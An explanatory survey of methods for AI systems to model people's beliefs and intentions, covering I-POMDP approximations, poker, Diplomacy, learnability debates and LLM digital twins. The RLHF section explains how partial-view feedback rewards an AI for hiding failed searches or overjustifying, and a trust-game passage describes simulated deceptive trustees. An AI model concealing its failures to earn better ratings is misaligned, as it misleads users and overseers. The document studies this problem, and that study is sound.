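A person can also plan well but start from false beliefs. *More Than Irrational*, a 2026 AAAI conference paper by Zhu, Katt and Kaski, models people who make sensible decisions based on faulty memories. Its simulated users walk through a T-shaped maze, where an object in a room at the bottom shows which arm leads to the reward. At each step, every memory of having seen the object has a fixed chance of disappearing.

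| Chance of losing a memory at each step | What the user does |
|---|---|
| 0% | Looks at the object once and goes straight to the correct arm |
| 40% | Looks at it several times before leaving |
| 70% | Forgets on the way and goes back to check |
| 100% | Guesses without looking |

Going back to check would look irrational to an observer who assumed everyone had a perfect memory. Zhu and colleagues instead try to infer how forgetful the user is. Their program considers many rates of forgetting and simulates what a user with each rate might remember. It then gives more weight to the rates that explain the user's latest move.

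They tested this on users with eleven rates, from 0 to 1 at intervals of 0.1. By the 45th step, the average error in the estimated rate had fallen by 90 per cent, and after 100 steps it was below 0.01. In their illustrated example, the true rate was 0.4, and the program took a while to rule out 0.6 because users with those two rates often behave alike.

The researchers then trained an AI assistant to use these estimates. It could remind the user what the object was, which carried a small penalty, or tell the user where to go, which carried a larger one. The assistant learned to leave users with good memories alone and to remind moderately forgetful ones. It relied more on directions for the most forgetful users, since those users would probably forget a reminder immediately.

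The users were all simulated, and the program was given how their forgetting worked, how the maze worked and what they had seen. It mainly had to estimate one number for each user. An AI dealing with the seller wouldn't know whether forgetfulness explained her behaviour, and it doesn't see most of what she sees. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic users.

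### What the seller will infer about the buyer

The AI also has to predict what the seller will conclude from the buyer's offers, and she may not reason by inverse planning.

In *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, Nakahashi and Yamada (2018) asked 47 adults in Japan to watch part of an agent's journey around a grid as it collected coloured shapes, and to rate how likely the agent was to be making each of four items. The grid contained several copies of some shapes, so there was more than one way to make each item.

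Full inverse planning involves checking, for every way of making each item, whether an efficient agent would have taken the path seen so far. Nakahashi and Yamada propose that people favour plans that are easy to predict from what the agent has already done. In their model, these are the plans with a short distance left to go. Over nine tasks, people's average ratings correlated at 0.765 with the probabilities from full inverse planning and at 0.916 with those from the new model. Full inverse planning tended to do worse when the agent had more types of shape left to collect, and therefore more possible plans.

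The researchers designed the tasks so that the two models would disagree, and the difference may be smaller in ordinary situations. On average, full inverse planning had a correlation of 0.513 with an individual participant's answers, compared with 0.738 for the new model when the researchers adjusted the strength of the bias for each person. The second figure is somewhat inflated because they chose the best strength after seeing that person's answers. A few participants matched full inverse planning more closely.

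In Baker and colleagues' mazes, people noticed when an agent had passed up a shortcut. They seem more likely to miss such clues when there are many plans to consider. A buyer who offers £380,000 may wrongly expect the seller to infer that he has had a survey. An AI that used full inverse planning to model her would make the same mistake.

### When the person giving feedback hasn't seen everything

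AI systems also learn what people want from feedback on the systems' work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, people rate or compare a system's outputs, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. Designers can misinterpret the ratings if they assume that the raters saw everything that happened.

Suppose the buyer asks an AI to search the property records for disputes, and the search fails one time in five. He values a successful search at 10 and a failed one at 0, but he sees only the AI's summary. When the summary doesn't mention a failure, he thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the search worked, so he rates the AI 9. An AI that reports its failures gets 9 four times out of five and 0 otherwise, an average of 7.2, while one that leaves them out gets 9 every time.

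Training on these ratings therefore rewards the AI for hiding failures. If it assumes the buyer saw everything, it will also conclude that he values a failed search at 9 as long as nobody mentions the failure.

Lang and colleagues proved in 2024 that, under certain conditions, training on feedback from people with a partial view is guaranteed to produce "deceptive inflation", "overjustification", or both. In deceptive inflation, the system makes its work look better than it is, as in this example. In overjustification, it gives up something of real value to make a good impression. The buyer's AI might, for instance, spend £200 of his money on certificates whose only purpose is to reassure him that it did the search.

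A system that knows what the evaluator saw and believed can sometimes correct for this. Suppose the AI knows that the buyer assumed a 90 per cent chance of success when he gave his rating of 9, and that he rates a reported failure 0. The AI assumes that a hidden failure is also worth 0 to him. If a successful search is worth V, then 0.9 × V + 0.1 × 0 = 9, so V = 10. But if no summary has ever reported a failure, the AI can't work out both values. His rating of 9 would fit someone who values success at 10 and failure at 0, or someone who values both at 9. Lang and colleagues showed that feedback is sometimes enough to recover what the person wants, but sometimes remains ambiguous even when the system knows exactly what the person could see.

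In 2025, Lang and Forré proposed modelling evaluators' beliefs about what an AI system has done, and studied when such a model removes the ambiguity. They also considered how to manage without an exact model of those beliefs, which matters because nobody can observe them directly. In the example, an AI that wrongly thought the buyer had assumed a 95 per cent chance of success would calculate a value of about 9.5 instead of 10. If it thought he had assumed only 50 per cent, it would get 18. If his scale stopped at 10, a value of 18 would at least show that the AI's model of him was wrong.

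## Approximate methods and what they give up

An I-POMDP allows infinitely many models of the other person, so any planner that runs on a real computer has to leave most of them out. Which ones it leaves out affects whose behavior it can predict.

### Following a sample of possible minds

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2009), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, replace the complete belief with a sample. Each item in the sample, or particle, contains one possible physical state and one possible model of the other agent, including that agent's beliefs. If 300 of 1,000 particles contain a damp wall, the AI's belief in damp is 30 per cent. Their *interactive particle filter* updates the sample after each action and observation:

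1. For each particle, solve the other agent's planning problem and pick the action they would take.
2. Sample how the two agents' actions change the physical state.
3. Make a copy of the particle for each observation the other agent might have made, and update their belief in each copy.
4. Weight each copy by the probability of that observation, multiplied by the probability of what the filter's own agent observed.
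5. Draw a new sample of the original size, in which copies with more weight are more likely to appear.

If the other agent is also modelling the first one, step 3 runs another particle filter one level down.

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz illustrate this on the two-player tiger game with two particles. The tiger is on the left in one particle and on the right in the other, and in both the second player gives each side a probability of 0.5. A player with that belief listens, so the tiger stays where it is. The second player may hear a growl from either side, which turns the two particles into four. The first player hears a growl from the left and no creak, which has probability 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765 if the tiger is on the left and 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135 if it is on the right.

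| Tiger | Growl the second player heard | Second player's belief that the tiger is on the left | Weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.765 = 0.650 | 72.25% |
| Left | Right | 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.765 = 0.115 | 12.75% |
| Right | Left | 0.85 | 0.15 × 0.135 = 0.020 | 2.25% |
| Right | Right | 0.15 | 0.85 × 0.135 = 0.115 | 12.75% |

The shares match the exact probabilities given earlier for this situation. The error comes from the last step, when the filter draws two particles from the four. There is a 72 per cent chance (0.85²) that both have the tiger on the left. The filter would then give that position a probability of 1, and no later growl could change that while both players kept listening. With 1,000 particles, the share with the tiger on the left would usually be within about two percentage points of 85 per cent.

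On a Pentium IV, a processor from the early 2000s, one update with 1,000 particles took a third of a second at level 1 and nearly 12 minutes at level 2. With a regular grid of 1,000 points covering the possible beliefs, an update took 85 seconds at level 1 and 77 minutes at level 2. A modern computer would be much faster, but level 2 would still take far longer than level 1, because each of the 1,000 particles at level 2 contains 1,000 particles of its own.

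The filter also doesn't solve the problem of looking ahead. With three actions and six observations, each step multiplies the number of possible beliefs by 18, so there are more than 100,000 by the fifth step. At level 1, planning took 1.4 seconds for two steps and 19 minutes for four, and the program ran out of memory at five. When it followed only a sample of the possible observations, it planned seven steps in 12 minutes. In a larger problem with 36 states, where a drone looks for a moving target on a three-by-three grid, planning four steps took two hours even with sampling.

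In practice the filter did much better than its guarantee. For three steps of the tiger game with 1,000 particles, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz could prove only that the average reward was within 77.6 of the best possible, but the worst error they saw was 2.8. They found no useful guarantee for level 2, where a small error in estimating the other player's belief can completely change that player's predicted action.

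In one approach, the first player knows everything about the second except what the second believes. *Learning Others' Intentional Models in Multi-Agent Settings Using Interactive POMDPs* (Han and Gmytrasiewicz, 2018) instead uses Bayesian inference and sampling to learn the other agent's model.

*Dynamic Particle Allocation to Solve Interactive POMDP Models for Social Decision Making* (Vallam, Ahuja and colleagues, 2019) adapts the filter to groups of people. In the paper's game, each player decides how much money to put into a common pot, which grows by a fixed factor and is then shared equally. The program gives more particles to the players it has mispredicted more often. Vallam and colleagues report that this learned about real players faster than dividing the particles equally, and that the I-POMDP matched people's contributions better than a POMDP did. But the rule could waste computation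 on someone who contributes at random, since no number of particles would make that person predictable.

### Planning for a limited set of beliefs

Interactive point-based value iteration, which Doshi and Perez published in 2008, extends single-agent planning methods that cover only selected beliefs. The designer lists some beliefs the other agent might start with, and the program works out every belief that agent could reach from them.

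The number of combinations of a state and a belief grows quickly as the program plans further ahead. Hoang and Low (2013), in *Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions*, tried the method on a game with 10 states, 3 actions and 8 observations. Planning two steps ahead involved 66,110 combinations. Planning three steps ahead involved 1,587,010, and the program ran out of memory.

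The designer's list must also include the other agent's actual starting belief, a requirement much like the grain of truth. In the house sale, the AI would have to guess the exact probability that the seller initially assigns to the buyer having had a survey.

### Assuming that the other person sees everything

Hoang and Low's method, I-POMDP Lite, assumes that the other agent can see the whole state and believes that everyone else can too. The program then only has to predict one set of action probabilities per state, instead of one for every belief the other agent might hold.

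The program predicts the other agent's actions level by level. At level 0, an agent assumes that the other acts at random. At each higher level, an agent assumes that the other reasons at one of the lower levels, with each equally likely unless the designer has better information. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of levels and the planning horizon. The program puts the predictions into an ordinary POMDP, so its own agent can still be uncertain about the state.

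In the game with 10 states, I-POMDP Lite took 24 seconds to plan ten steps ahead, while the point-based method took 177 seconds to plan two steps. The table gives each method's average total reward over 1,000 matches of 40 stages.

| Opponent | Point-based method, two steps | I-POMDP Lite, ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sees part of the state | 13.3 | 17.4 |
| Sees the whole state | −37.9 | 24.7 |

I-POMDP Lite won by more even against the opponent with only a partial view, which broke its assumption that opponents see everything. Hoang and Low attribute this partly to the method looking further ahead, and partly to observations good enough that this opponent acted much as if it saw everything. Both opponents were programs, and so was the scripted "human driver" in their other experiment, at a road junction, so neither experiment measured how well the method predicts people.

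They also prove that the loss from mispredicting the other agent is at most proportional to the prediction error. But for the 10-state game, assuming a player can lose as much as they can win at each stage, this guarantee is useful only if every predicted probability is within a tenth of a percentage point of the true one.

*Intention-Aware Planning under Uncertainty for Interacting with Self-Interested, Boundedly Rational Agents* (Hoang and Low, 2012) argues that assuming the other agent sees everything is sensible when that agent senses better than the program, as a person might, or when underestimating an opponent would be dangerous. In the house sale, though, this assumption would rule out the possibility that the seller has never looked behind the plaster.

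On the earlier figures for evasive sellers, a smooth answer lowers the chance of damp from 30 to 21 per cent. An AI that assumed every seller knew the state of her wall would put the chance at 9 per cent. If repairs cost £30,000, it would estimate the expected cost of damp at about £2,600 instead of £6,200, and might advise against a survey that was worth having.

### Giving the other person a small memory

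Sonu and Doshi (2012), in *Generalized and Bounded Policy Iteration for Finitely-Nested Interactive POMDPs*, replace the other agent's beliefs with a controller, a small machine with a fixed number of nodes. Each node has an action and a rule for which node comes next after each observation. In the one-player tiger problem, for example, listening until one side leads by two growls and then opening a door takes five nodes. Three are for listening, one each for when the left is ahead by one growl, the right is ahead by one, or the two are tied. The other two are for opening a door.

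The program starts with a simple controller at each level and calculates the average reward from every node. It replaces a node if it can find one that does better in every physical state and at every node of the other agent's controller. It works from the lowest level up, because each controller serves as the model of the other agent for the level above. The controllers stay the same size, which keeps the number of combinations from growing rapidly. But the program can get stuck with a mediocre controller that no single node replacement would improve, and Sonu and Doshi's method for escaping doesn't always work.

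The table gives results for the two-player tiger game. The point-based figures come from an earlier study, so hardware differences may explain part of the gap in running time.

| Level | Bounded policy iteration: time | Average reward | Point-based method: time | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 s | 11.3 | 2,000 s | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1,109 s | 12.5 | 696 s | 3.2 |
| 3 | 3,533 s | 13.0 | none reported | none reported |
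| 4 | 3,232 s | 13.2 | none reported | none reported |

Level 4 took 47 times as long as level 1 and raised the reward by less than two points. The method handled a 99-state game between investigators and money launderers in 23 minutes at level 1, but level 2 took well over the researchers' two-hour limit.

A controller can only respond to differences that its nodes record. If an insulting first offer still affects the seller three weeks later, her controller needs separate nodes for the case where she received one and the case where she didn't.

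### Searching ahead in a game of trust

Hula, Montague and Dayan (2015), in *Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange*, applied nested modelling to records of real people. In their game, an investor receives 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and sends any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much to return.

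The model groups each player's choices into five categories and gives each player one of three levels of guilt about earning more than the other. Players assume that their partner plans as far ahead as they do and reasons exactly one level below them. Even with these simplifications, ten rounds allow about 10¹⁴ sequences of choices (25¹⁰).

Their program is a version of POMCP, the sampling planner that played Pac-Man, and it treats the partner's guilt level as the hidden fact. It runs more simulations of the choices that have done well so far. The simulated partner also has to learn during the game, so the program still has to do some belief updates.

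The structure of the game saves more work. At the lowest level, the order of past rounds doesn't matter, so the program can merge many histories. Some neighbouring levels also produce identical behaviour. For example, a trustee who thinks the investor isn't learning gains nothing by planning, so the investor can use the same model for a trustee who plans and one who doesn't.

Earlier studies of this game modelled people as planning only two steps ahead. At that depth, the new method with 10,000 simulations was about 200 times faster than the method those studies used. It could also plan seven or nine steps ahead, and with up to 25,000 simulations it chose a first move in under two minutes.

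Simulated games with the longer horizon showed a kind of deception. A trustee who models the investor's beliefs can return generous amounts at first, then keep more once the investor trusts them. An investor who models such a trustee and plans seven steps ahead grows cautious. The same depth of reasoning doesn't protect an investor who plans only two steps ahead, and a trustee who plans seven exploits that investor for nearly the whole game.

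Hula and colleagues then tested whether the method could recover players' settings from 2,025 simulated games. It identified guilt reliably but sometimes overestimated the trustee's level. It also often classified far-sighted investors as short-sighted when their trustee was short-sighted. An investor gains nothing by planning ahead with such a partner, so both kinds of investor behave alike, and more simulations couldn't distinguish them.

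The human data came from 195 pairs, including some in which the trustee had borderline personality disorder. By the researchers' measure of fit, the model gave a typical probability of about 31 per cent to the choice a player made, compared with 20 per cent for guessing among five categories. The previous model's figures were about 30 per cent for investors but only 21 per cent for trustees.

Looking further ahead can't explain all of that improvement. A version of the new model limited to two steps also predicted trustees' choices better than guessing, and both versions assumed noisier choices than the previous model did. The researchers also fitted each player's settings to the same ten rounds used to measure the fit, so the 31 per cent doesn't show how well the model would predict a new round.

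### Using a language model to suggest explanations

All these methods require a designer to write down the possible preferences and actions. Two hybrids from 2025 use a language model for much of that work. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham have the language model propose what a person might be thinking and estimate how likely each action would be in each case. An ordinary program then applies Bayes' rule. They report that the hybrid gave near-optimal answers on a task based on earlier inverse-planning experiments and did better than the language models alone.

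Suppose the seller answers an offer by saying that she must speak to her daughter first. A language model might propose these explanations and estimate the figures in the two middle columns:

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance that she would say this | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her daughter owns part of the house | 20% | 60% | 52% |
| She is waiting for another bidder | 50% | 10% | 22% |
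| She isn't sure she wants to sell | 30% | 20% | 26% |

This method handles an answer that no designer would have listed in advance. Bayes' rule combines the language model's estimates correctly, but it does not make them more accurate. If the model had estimated 30 per cent instead of 60 in the first row, the probability that the daughter owns part of the house would be 35 per cent instead of 52.

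*AutoToM*, by Zhang, Jin and colleagues, also automates the choice of what to include in the model. It starts with a simple model of the person. If the answer remains uncertain, it adds another mental variable, such as a belief, or includes more of the earlier events. Zhang and colleagues tested it on five sets of theory-of-mind questions and report that it was more accurate on average than the language models they compared it with. Two of the five sets were ToMi and Hi-ToM, whose harder questions need less reasoning than their wording suggests, according to You and colleagues.

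Uncertainty is also an unreliable sign that something is missing. The AI that overlooked the boundary dispute grew more confident with each evasive answer, so a program that expanded its model only when uncertain might never add the dispute.

*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, by Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), describes a method closer to a particle filter. A language model generates several hypotheses about a person's thoughts and reweights them as the story continues. The hypotheses can describe anything that fits in a sentence, but the method still depends on the model generating the right one.

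### Winning at poker without modelling the opponent

Poker programs have beaten professionals at a game far too large to search completely. The version of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em used in these matches has about 10¹⁶¹ situations in which a player must decide what to do. In 2017 Libratus, a program by Brown and Sandholm, played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals and won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand, where a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets.

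Libratus mostly avoided the problem of predicting its opponents. It calculated a policy close to a Nash equilibrium for a simplified version of poker that treated similar hands and bets as the same. During play, it solved the rest of the current hand in more detail. Overnight, it added responses to bets its opponents had often made, to repair weaknesses in its own policy rather than to model each player.

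In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses among the three options at random, with equal probability, breaks even on average against anyone, without knowing anything about them. But that player also only breaks even against someone who always chooses rock, whom a player with a good model would beat every time. In any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium policy at least breaks even on average if the players take turns in each position, but it doesn't seek out a particular person's mistakes.

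With more than two players, an equilibrium policy no longer gives this protection. Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus still beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, using a policy calculated with about $150 of cloud computing. In 2023, Schmid and colleagues' *Student of Games* combined search, learning and game-theoretic reasoning in one algorithm that could play chess, Go, poker and the hidden-movement game Scotland Yard.

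These results show that a program can play well even when the number of possibilities is enormous. They are much weaker evidence that a program can predict a seller, because poker's rules specify every legal action and the exact chance of each hidden card, and a house sale has no such rules. A house sale also isn't purely competitive, so no equilibrium policy can guarantee the buyer a good result whatever the seller does.

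### Diplomacy and the need to match people's habits

Diplomacy is harder to play without a model of people, because players need allies. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent by self-play, without human games or messages between players. The agent played very well in a two-player version. In the full seven-player game, it learned a workable strategy that differed from the way people play and was incompatible with the strategies of agents that had learned from human games.

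Cicero, which Meta researchers presented in 2022, had to negotiate with people in writing. The researchers first trained a model to imitate human moves, taking into account the messages players had exchanged. They then combined those predictions with a search for good moves. If τ(a) is the probability that the imitation model gives to action a, and u(a) is the action's expected value given what the other players are likely to do, the search favours actions in proportion to

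τ(a) × exp(u(a)/λ)

The number λ controls how closely the result follows human habits. Suppose people choose one move 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, but the second is worth one point more. The second move gets a probability of 22 per cent with λ = 10, about 40 per cent with λ = 1, and about 93 per cent with λ = 0.25. Cicero used this kind of calculation to predict the other players and to choose its own moves. Its language model then wrote messages to fit the plan.

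In 40 anonymous online games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of players who took part in more than one game. It predicted what people tend to do in a given position after given messages, and didn't build a profile of each opponent across games.

Later work suggests that Cicero's success depended more on its moves than on its negotiating. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan and colleagues had people play about two dozen games with it. Cicero still played strongly, but the researchers found that its ability to deceive and persuade was limited. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) introduced software that lets general-purpose language models play the full game, including messages, without special training.

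Cicero's designers had about 40,000 human games with messages to learn from, all played under the same rules. To model the seller the same way, the AI's designers would need records of many negotiations like hers, including what the two sides wrote to each other and what each knew at the time.

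## Learning to predict people from data

Cicero's imitation model learned from recorded games without working out each player's beliefs and goals. A designer can fit a model to other kinds of behaviour in the same way, given records of situations and of what people did in them. If s is a situation, b is what the person did and θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, training looks for the θ that makes

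Σ log p(b | s, θ)

as large as possible, where the sum runs over all the records. The trained model can then make a prediction without solving a planning problem for every mind the person might have.

Most of the computation now happens during training, and the predictions depend heavily on the records. If a designer has records of 10,000 house sales, each described by 20 yes-or-no facts, they cover less than 1 per cent of the more than one million possible combinations. For the rest, the model has to rely on similar cases, and its design affects which cases it treats as similar.

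The choice of training records can also bias a model's predictions. Suppose 100 sellers each receive an offer 5 per cent below the asking price. Forty accept, and 20 of the others later agree on a higher price with the same buyer. If an estate agency keeps files only on completed sales, it has 60 files, and the seller accepted the first offer in 40 of them. A model trained on these files would estimate the chance of acceptance at 67 per cent instead of 40, and more files of the same kind wouldn't correct the error.

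### The argument that learning is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue that no amount of progress in training will make it feasible to learn human-like behaviour from data. They imagine an engineer who works under ideal conditions, and their argument runs as follows:

1. Human thinking is a form of computation, so some program produces human behaviour.
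2. The engineer can draw error-free examples from D, the distribution of situations and of what people do in them.
3. The engineer can use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet, to find a program no longer than some limit K.
4. The program only has to match human behaviour slightly more often than chance, and the method only has to find such a program with a small probability.
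5. Even this task is intractable.
6. Real engineers have worse data and higher aims, so their task is at least as hard.

The fourth premise sets a very low standard. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ the ones a person might show in situation s. A program A is good enough if

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

where n is the number of binary digits needed to describe a situation. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. Suppose there are eight possible replies to an offer and a person might give two of them. A random reply would then be human-like 25 per cent of the time. With n = 10,000 and d = 2, the program would have to be right 25.000001 per cent of the time.

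To prove the fifth step, van Rooij and colleagues use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Each example is a string of n binary digits with a label of 0 or 1. The examples are guaranteed to fit one of two cases. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to decide which. Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, even though the two cases are very different.

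Suppose someone had a fast method for learning human-like behaviour. They could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviour, and test the resulting program on new examples. If the program was right 55 per cent of the time, 10,000 tests would almost certainly be enough to distinguish it from a coin toss. If the program beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist. If repeated attempts never produced a program that beat chance, the labels would almost certainly be unpredictable. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result.

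Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys", which may look human-like in casual tests but fail rigorous ones. They conclude the same about individual abilities such as language and reasoning. Building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, they argue, because a fast way to build the pieces and join them would be a fast way to build the whole. They don't deny that a computer could in principle think like a person.

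### Whether people are a hard case

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof uses D in two senses. In the second premise, D describes how people behave, but in the proof, the learning method receives examples from any distribution that a program can sample in polynomial time. A method might work on human behaviour but fail on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case there is no contradiction.

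The proof works if the method must succeed on every such distribution. But then it shows only that some computable patterns are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would apply if "human behaviour" were replaced by "labels in ImageNet", a collection of photographs that neural networks have classified successfully since 2012. That example alone isn't decisive, because ImageNet is a single task and intractability concerns how difficulty grows as inputs get larger. His other example covers images of any size. Deciding whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale is easy to learn at every size, yet the proof would seem to show that it is intractable too.

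Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learning method can use. For example, chess players make legal moves, and people writing letters mostly write grammatical sentences. A method's built-in preference for some patterns over others is its *inductive bias*. A bias that matches the structure of people's behaviour can make it easy to learn predictions that would otherwise be infeasible to learn.

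Suppose a seller's reply depends on ten yes-or-no facts. There are 1,024 situations, and 2¹⁰²⁴ rules that assign "accept" or "refuse" to each. If all the rules are equally likely, seeing her replies in 1,000 situations reveals nothing about her replies in the other 24. But if her reply depends on just one of the ten facts, only 20 rules are possible, and her replies in ten randomly chosen situations will identify the right one about 98 per cent of the time.

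To repair the proof, somebody would have to define "human-like" behaviour with mathematical precision and show that it is hard to learn. One route Guerzhoy considers is that people can carry out complicated procedures with pen and paper, including encryption, whose results can be extremely hard to predict. A seller could consult a secret list of random digits to decide whether to accept each offer, and no model could learn to predict her. But we would learn little from this about how people normally behave, and if the data included her working, the task might become easy. It also isn't clear that people can carry out every possible procedure.

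The objection seems right. The theorem shows that no fast method can learn everything, but it doesn't show that people are among the things that fast methods can't learn. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, and human behaviour may still be intractable to learn. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how well fitted models predict people. Van Rooij and Guest repeated their conclusion in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where they warn psychologists against replacing the people they study with AI systems.

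### Digital twins of 1,784 people

A *digital twin* is a language model that receives information about a real person and has to answer as that person would. The model has learned general patterns of human behaviour from its training text, and the personal information is meant to adapt those patterns to the individual.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test so far. The test used the Twin-2K-500 data set, which contains the answers of more than 2,000 Americans to over 500 questions on topics such as their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Answering took nearly two and a half hours on average. The researchers invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies covered topics such as hiring by algorithm, online privacy and sharing false news, and measured 164 outcomes. A digital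 twin of each participant answered the same questions.

Each twin was GPT-4.1 with a person's earlier answers in the prompt. For comparison, the researchers also tested the model with only 14 demographic facts about each person, such as age, education and political party, and with no personal information.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
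| All the earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The difference in accuracy between the twins and the demographic version was small enough to be due to chance. The twins outperformed the model given no information about the participants by only 0.014. That model still had a nonzero correlation because participants in some studies saw different versions of a question, and its answers could vary with the version.

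Other models didn't do much better. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, several versions of Gemini including Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained further on the Twin-2K-500 answers. The best overall result came from the original GPT-4.1 with its random variation set to zero, which reached an accuracy of 0.752 and a correlation of 0.232. Centaur, which other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments, did worse than GPT. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had no advantage over the older GPT-4.1 on these questions, though models released since then may do better.

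### What the accuracy figures measure

An accuracy of 0.748 doesn't mean that the twins gave the right answer three-quarters of the time. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues calculated

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the twin's answer and the person's) ÷ (range of the scale)

On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. This measure rewards safe answers near the middle of the scale. If people's answers were spread evenly over the scale, a program that always answered 4 would score 0.71 without using any information about them.

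Correlation measures whether people who give higher answers have twins that also give higher answers. Suppose two people of the same age and background rate how little control they feel they have, and one answers 2 and the other 4. Each twin is wrong by one point whether the twins answer 3 and 3 or 3 and 5, but only the second pair of answers puts the two people in the right order. Similarly, on a real question about lack of control, using all the earlier answers instead of demographics raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy only rose from 0.892 to 0.907.

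A correlation of 0.2 is still low. A straight-line prediction from the twins' answers would explain only 4% of the variation between people (0.2 squared is 0.04). If the AI used twins this accurate to guess which of two sellers was more likely to accept an offer, it would do only slightly better than a coin toss.

An earlier experiment seemed much more encouraging. In *Generative agent simulations of 1,000 people* (2024), Park and colleagues built agents from two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 people. Peng and colleagues report that these agents achieved a relative accuracy of 85 per cent on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. This figure is the agents' accuracy divided by the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers when they retook the survey. For example, if people repeated 80 per cent of their answers, the agents' accuracy would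 be 68 per cent.

Park and colleagues also reported much higher correlations than the mega-study, but they calculated them across questions for each person, rather than across people for each question. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose people on average rate three statements 6, 4 and 2, and one person rates them 7, 4 and 2. A model that answers 6, 4 and 2 for everybody can't distinguish between people, but its answers have a correlation of 0.99 with this person's because they reflect which statements are popular.

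*Database Report* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) published the Twin-2K-500 data along with the original test of its twins, which had a result similar to that of the interview agents. According to Peng and colleagues, the twins' accuracy was 0.72, or 88 per cent of people's consistency with themselves, which implies that people's own consistency was about 0.82. If it was the same in the mega-study, relative accuracy there would be 91 per cent for the twins, 90 per cent for the model that knew nothing about anyone, and 77 per cent for random answers. A high relative accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a twin has captured an individual.

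Comparing a model with people's own consistency allows for the randomness in their answers, but that consistency isn't a strict upper limit on the model's accuracy. Suppose someone answers yes 70 per cent of the time and no 30 per cent, at random. Two of their answers agree 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a model that always predicts yes is right 70 per cent of the time. Its relative accuracy is 121 per cent (70/58). The noise ceiling described earlier can therefore be higher than the person's own consistency.

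The interview agents may also have had an easier test. Peng and colleagues couldn't check how much the interviews overlapped with the survey questions, because the data aren't public. If somebody spends ten minutes of an interview discussing their religion, predicting their answers about religion partly means looking them up. The mega-study tested predictions about new topics, which is closer to what an AI would have to do with a house seller. But the two studies also used different kinds of personal information, so we can't tell from them whether interviews are better than questionnaires. A fair test would give both kinds of twin the same new questions and score them the same way.

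### How the twins differed from people

Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers were closer to what the model said when it knew little or nothing about a person than to what the person actually said. With every scale converted to run from 0 to 1, a twin's answer differed on average by 0.132 from the model's answer based on demographics alone, by 0.175 from its answer based on no information about the person, and by 0.252 from the real person's answer. The researchers take this as evidence that the twins rely on stereotypes. *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, the announcement on Scimex of the study's publication in *Science Advances*, gives the example of a twin that answers as an average woman instead of as a particular one.

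These distances are weaker evidence than they look. Because people's answers are partly random, even an excellent prediction would be some distance from the real answer. Two cautious predictions about the same person could easily be closer to each other than to the person's real answer.

The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Whether this is a fault depends on what the twins are for. If a model can achieve a correlation of only 0.2, it minimizes its squared error by giving answers that vary one-fifth as much as people's. A good guess about one seller should therefore stay close to the average. But a researcher who wants a thousand twins to stand in for a thousand sellers needs their answers to vary as much as real sellers' do.

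Other differences are clearer mistakes. The twins correctly answered factual questions that people often got wrong. An AI that relied on such a twin might expect a seller to know the rules on disclosing damp when she had never heard of them. The twins' answers also showed more trust in other people, and more willingness to accept hiring by algorithm, than their human counterparts' answers did. The twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate political views.

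The twins' answers could also depend on whether an experiment was already famous. People tend to stay with the default option. The twins showed this tendency strongly in a classic experiment, but they didn't show it in a new one. The model's training data probably included descriptions of the classic experiment. Testing a model only on published experiments can therefore overestimate how well it predicts behaviour in new situations.

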